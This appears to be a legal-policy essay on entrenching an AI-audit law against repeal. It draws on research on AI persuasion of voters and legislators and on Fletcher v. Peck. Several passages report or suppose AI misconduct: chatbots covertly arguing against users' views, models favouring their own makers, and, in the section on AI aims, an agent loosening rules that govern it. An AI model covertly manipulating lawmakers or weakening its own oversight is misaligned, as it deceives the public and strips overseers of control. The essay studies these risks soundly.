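The clearest recorded case is from June 2025, when the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board usually receives a handful of comments on a proposal, but this time it received more than 20,000 messages opposing the fees through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the fees seven to five, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. When staff contacted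 a small sample of the supposed senders, three of the five who answered said they knew nothing about the messages. Canary Media reports that environmental and health advocates have pressed officials to investigate.

The case is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. Reporters could not establish how the campaign used AI. Its organiser said almost 40 local governments also opposed the fees, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. The board also declined to make a new rule rather than repealing an existing one. But seven of 12 votes is 58 per cent, so a binding two-thirds requirement would have stopped a repeal by the same margin.

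Experiments measure persuasion more directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, debaters who had practised against it did equally well.

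*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven AI models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to AI led people to sign real petitions, but the effects on opinions did not predict the effects on behaviour. A chatbot might therefore change many minds about AI audits but prompt few letters to legislators, or prompt many letters while changing few minds.

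These experiments pay people to have a political conversation they might never start themselves. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some voters' chatbots covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open argument with a chatbot moved a comparison group by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten people with the covert version never encountered its argument, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged talk about economics.

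These numbers give a rough idea of when a two-thirds requirement would stop a repeal. In a chamber of 100, a repeal campaign with 51 votes would need 16 more. A one-point shift would leave it far short, but a 21-point shift would be more than enough. The comparison is loose because none of these experiments tested legislators deciding how to vote. The participants were voters considering a subject on which few had firm opinions, whereas legislators answer to parties and constituents and also hear from opponents who can use AI themselves.

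### Legislators who rely on AI advice

Many legislators and their staff already use AI. According to The Economist (2026), the National Conference of State Legislatures found that 44 per cent of American state legislative staff used it in their work in 2025, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a poll in March 2026 use it too, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). In Congress, staff use chatbots to prepare hearing questions and draft amendments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of a defence bill.

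A legislator who asks a chatbot about a repeal bill starts the kind of conversation that Velez and colleagues found to be rare among voters. The chatbot's own leanings matter more in such conversations. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these leanings. They made six models choose sides on 220 questions that have no agreed answer. Then, in new conversations, a user who leaned one way asked each model for help.

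On public policy, three of the models mostly followed the user's view, one tended to push its own, and two usually gave no verdict. Across all subjects, models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46 per cent of replies when they had chosen the opposite side, but in only 16 per cent when they had chosen the same side. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, the model did not state its own view. A member leaning towards repeal might therefore get encouragement from one chatbot and resistance from another, usually without learning why.

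Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly would catch random errors but not such a bias, because the bias would be consistent across the answers. Kent Roe, a South Dakota legislator who uses the Grok chatbot to improve his bills, told News From The States that he asks a question ten times and trusts the tool if nine of the answers are similar.

AI models may be especially unreliable on laws that affect their makers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more gently than other companies'. The researchers found no evidence of this in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. In one reply, which they picked as an extreme example, DeepSeek's model denied that an allegation against DeepSeek was a reason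 to regulate the company more. The study did not test advice on legislation, but models could plausibly show the same favouritism when asked about repealing audit requirements for their makers.

A two-thirds rule works best against errors that members make separately. Suppose each of 100 members has an even chance of misjudging a repeal. If their errors are independent, the chance that 67 or more of them make the same mistake is less than one in 2,000. If they all follow the same AI model, the chance is one in two, and the higher threshold makes no difference. Real legislatures fall in between. However, in *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents for legal work to rely on a few underlying models, which would make errors more likely to coincide.

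Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that politicians may formally keep the power to decide while AI systems tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. This is a forecast, and although the surveys show that legislators use AI, they don't show how often its advice changes a vote.

### AI systems with aims of their own

Kolt argues that an AI agent with influence over the rules that apply to it could write lenient ones. His example is an agent that loosens cryptocurrency regulation because the regulation hinders agents' online transactions. By the same logic, an agent that helped draft AI law might weaken section 1. As evidence that AI already helps write its own rules, he notes that Claude models supplied some first-draft text for the document Anthropic uses to guide their behaviour. But as he acknowledges, Anthropic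 invited them to contribute, so the example does not show a model seeking weaker rules.

One proposed safeguard is legal alignment, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) defines as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. The paper presents it as a minimum standard that other safety work should supplement. A legally aligned system would respect section 1 while it was in force. But campaigning for repeal is lawful, so such a system could obey the audit law and still argue against it. Kolt also warns that using law to steer AI systems becomes circular if AI systems help to write the law.

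Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have had to pay attention to their citizens partly because they need their taxes and labour. If AI systems came to do most of the work, governments would depend more on AI profits and less on people. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. In such a state, human legislators might repeal section 1 because the developers had become the government's main source of income, even if no AI system wanted the repeal. Section 2 would count those legislators' votes, but it could not make them listen to the public again.

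### Could a law void only the repeals that AI procured?

A drafter might try to avoid blocking honest repeals by making a repeal of section 1 void only if AI systems procured it. Litigants have similarly asked courts to void laws procured by bribery.

In January 1795 Georgia's legislature sold about 35 million acres, much of what is now Alabama and Mississippi, to four land companies for $500,000, less than two cents an acre. Nearly every member who voted for the sale had a financial stake in it. Angry voters elected a new legislature, which declared the sale void in 1796. But the companies had already resold much of the land to investors in other states. One investor, John Peck, sold 15,000 acres to Robert Fletcher in 1803 and promised that the title was good. Fletcher then sued him, arguing among other things that the bribery and the 1796 repeal had destroyed the title. The two men probably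 arranged the dispute to get a ruling that the title was sound.

The Supreme Court ruled for Peck in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). Chief Justice John Marshall doubted that a law's validity could depend on its makers' motives. He asked whether a court would need proof of direct corruption or only of undue influence, and how many legislators must have been affected. He doubted that judges had the power to intervene if a majority was corrupt, and he saw no clear principle for them to apply if only a minority was. He thought it would be "indecent in the extreme" to investigate a state's corruption in a private dispute over a contract.

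Marshall accepted that one legislature can repeal another's general laws, but held that Georgia could not take back land that innocent buyers had since acquired. His reasons included the Constitution's ban on state laws that impair contracts. The honest repeal therefore failed to undo the corrupt sale.

The suspect law in the example Act's case would be the repeal. Marshall's questions would be just as hard to answer if a chatbot had drafted the repeal bill, or had changed the minds of three members in a chamber that passed it by five votes. A later legislature would have a better remedy than Georgia's legislature had, because developers would not own a right to avoid audits and a simple majority could restore section 1. But Marshall wrote of the land sales that "the past cannot be recalled by the most absolute power," and the later legislature likewise could not undo what had happened between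 the repeal and the restoration.

Courts also refuse to look behind the official text of a law. *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* made the presiding officers' signatures conclusive, defeating importers who argued that a tariff law lacked a section both chambers had passed. In Britain, George Pickin alleged that the railway authority had misled Parliament to obtain a private Act that defeated his claim to land beside a disused line. The House of Lords held in *Pickin v British Railways Board* (1974) that courts cannot investigate such an allegation. Since courts will not investigate alleged fraud by an Act's promoter, they are even less likely to set aside a repeal because a chatbot persuaded legislators to pass it. American judges do sometimes examine a legislature's purpose, for example when claimants allege racial discrimination, but they do so to enforce a constitutional right, and no constitution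 gives people a right to lawmaking free of AI influence.

Proving AI involvement would be difficult even if a court agreed to hear the case. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a program to recognise AI writing. It classified 2.1 per cent of British parliamentary statements from early 2026 as AI-written, up from 0.1 per cent in 2021, and 6.5 per cent of Swedish members' motions from the 2025–26 session. Counting any text with at least one suspicious paragraph raised the British figure to about 15 per cent, but this method produces more false alarms. None of the texts disclosed any AI use.

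A clause that invalidated any repeal with AI-written passages would void more good-faith repeals each year. If the clause applied only when AI had been decisive, applying it would require proof of how members would otherwise have voted. A legislature could more easily require companies to disclose their use of AI in lobbying and punish those that hide it, without making a repeal's validity depend on what they disclosed.

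### Binding a legislature before the pressure comes

Supporters of entrenchment can argue that legislators who expect later repeal campaigns to be better funded and more persuasive should set a higher threshold for repeal now, while AI's influence is still limited and they are under less pressure. But industry pressure has already weakened several AI laws, and the ballot measure that OpenAI backed in 2026 would have required a two-thirds vote even to strengthen its protections. A legislature that entrenched its first AI law might therefore preserve the version developers preferred.

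Repealing a necessary audit may also be an irreversible mistake, because restoring section 1 will not recall a dangerous model that has already spread. If a legislature instead keeps a useless audit for two years, developers lose money, but a later vote can end the waste. This difference is a good reason for caution about repeal, but only as long as the audits work. If section 2 kept outdated tests in place, they might give false assurance about dangers they no longer detect, and keeping the law unchanged could lead to the irreversible accident.

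A two-thirds requirement would not guarantee people time to examine a repeal, because once a campaign has persuaded enough members, they can repeal the law in an afternoon. The Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days in February 2026, and several members told KMUW (2026) that the pace had encouraged them to use AI.

A majority that cannot reach two-thirds could also stop the audits without repealing section 1, for example by cutting the auditor's budget, and AI might find less obvious ways. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier's prediction that an AI system told to maximise profit legally would discover loopholes people might never notice.

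### A worked illustration

Nobody knows the numbers that would show whether a higher threshold does more good than harm, but invented ones show what the answer depends on. Consider only attempts to repeal section 1 that would win a simple majority. Let *q* be the chance that such an attempt is mistaken, *H* the harm if a mistaken repeal succeeds, and *C* the cost of blocking a sound one. The higher threshold blocks a mistaken attempt with probability *b* and a sound one with probability *s*. Entrenchment helps when

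*q × b × H > (1 − q) × s × C*

The left side is the expected harm that entrenchment prevents, and the right side is the expected cost that it causes.

| Invented case | *q* | *H* | *C* | *b* | *s* | Harm prevented | Cost caused | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lobbying | 0.4 | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 6 | Yes |
| AI wins large majorities for mistaken repeals | 0.4 | 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | No |
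| The audits are out of date | 0.1 | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 18 | No |
| AI wins large majorities and the harm is catastrophic | 0.4 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 40 | 6 | Yes |

With the first row's values for *q*, *H* and *C*, entrenchment helps if *b* is more than 0.3 times *s*. If AI made every repeal more popular, whether sound or mistaken, *b* and *s* would fall together and the answer would stay the same. The answer changes if AI persuasion mainly promotes mistaken repeals, for instance because the companies that gain from those repeals pay for most of the persuasion.

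The last row shows why people who fear a catastrophe find entrenchment attractive, but the result depends on *C* being much smaller than the harm from a catastrophe. If a sound repeal would replace the audits with a better test, and blocking it could lead to the same catastrophe, then *C* is also 1,000. The expected harm from entrenchment rises to 300, which far exceeds the expected benefit.

The formula assumes that section 2 has legal force. If courts and legislators ignore it, *b* and *s* are both close to zero, and the clause makes little difference. The formula also doesn't account for evasion by a blocked majority. If that majority stops the audits by cutting their budget, the higher threshold prevents less harm than *b* implies.

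### Five designs for the example Act

A simple majority at Westminster or in Congress could repeal the audits and remove any of the following clauses in the same Act. The clauses would have different effects while legislators complied with them, and some would be harder to remove if they were part of a higher law.

| Design | What it does to an AI-driven repeal | Main weakness | Could a later legislature simply remove it? |
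|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds vote | Stops a narrow majority | Fails against a large majority and blocks updates | Yes, unless a state constitution imposes it |
| Second vote after six months | Gives critics time and members a chance to reconsider | Persuasion may outlast the delay | Yes, by repealing the delay and the audits together |
| Published review led by named people | Exposes weak arguments and undisclosed AI use | Members can ignore its findings | Yes, and courts would probably uphold a repeal that skipped it |
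| Two-thirds vote for weakening only | Stops a narrow majority but lets it improve the audits | Somebody must decide what counts as weakening | Yes, unless voters enact it in a state such as California that protects initiatives |
| Two-thirds rule that expires after five years unless renewed | Protects the audits for a limited period | Opponents can wait | Yes, and it lapses if the legislature does nothing |

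The delay would have to be long. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A pause of a few weeks would leave much of an effect like this in place. A six-month delay would also give critics time to find errors in the case for repeal, whether or not the persuasion had faded.

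Reviewers could ask models from several companies the same questions about whether the audits are worthwhile, publish the answers, and require supporters of repeal to say which AI tools they used. They would have to ask many times, because Finke and Casper needed hundreds of news stories and 25 different prompts to detect favouritism that an ordinary user would miss. Named people should also reach the conclusions themselves, because Kulveit and colleagues predict that human reviews of AI decisions may come to depend on more AI.

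The expiry date should apply to the voting rule, not to the audit requirement in section 1. If the audit requirement expired, its opponents would only have to block a vote on renewal, which is usually easier than passing a repeal.

A delay combined with a review has the advantage of postponing a sound repeal rather than blocking it, so the only loss is six more months of unnecessary audits. Suppose that in the illustration this loss is 2 instead of 20 and that it applies to every sound repeal, so *s* is 1. With *q* at 0.4 and *H* at 100, the delay is worthwhile if it leads members to abandon more than 3 per cent of mistaken repeals. A two-thirds rule that blocked half of all sound repeals would have to stop more than 15 per cent of mistaken ones to be worthwhile. But the delay helps only if members comply with it, and a majority that AI had thoroughly convinced might see no reason to wait.
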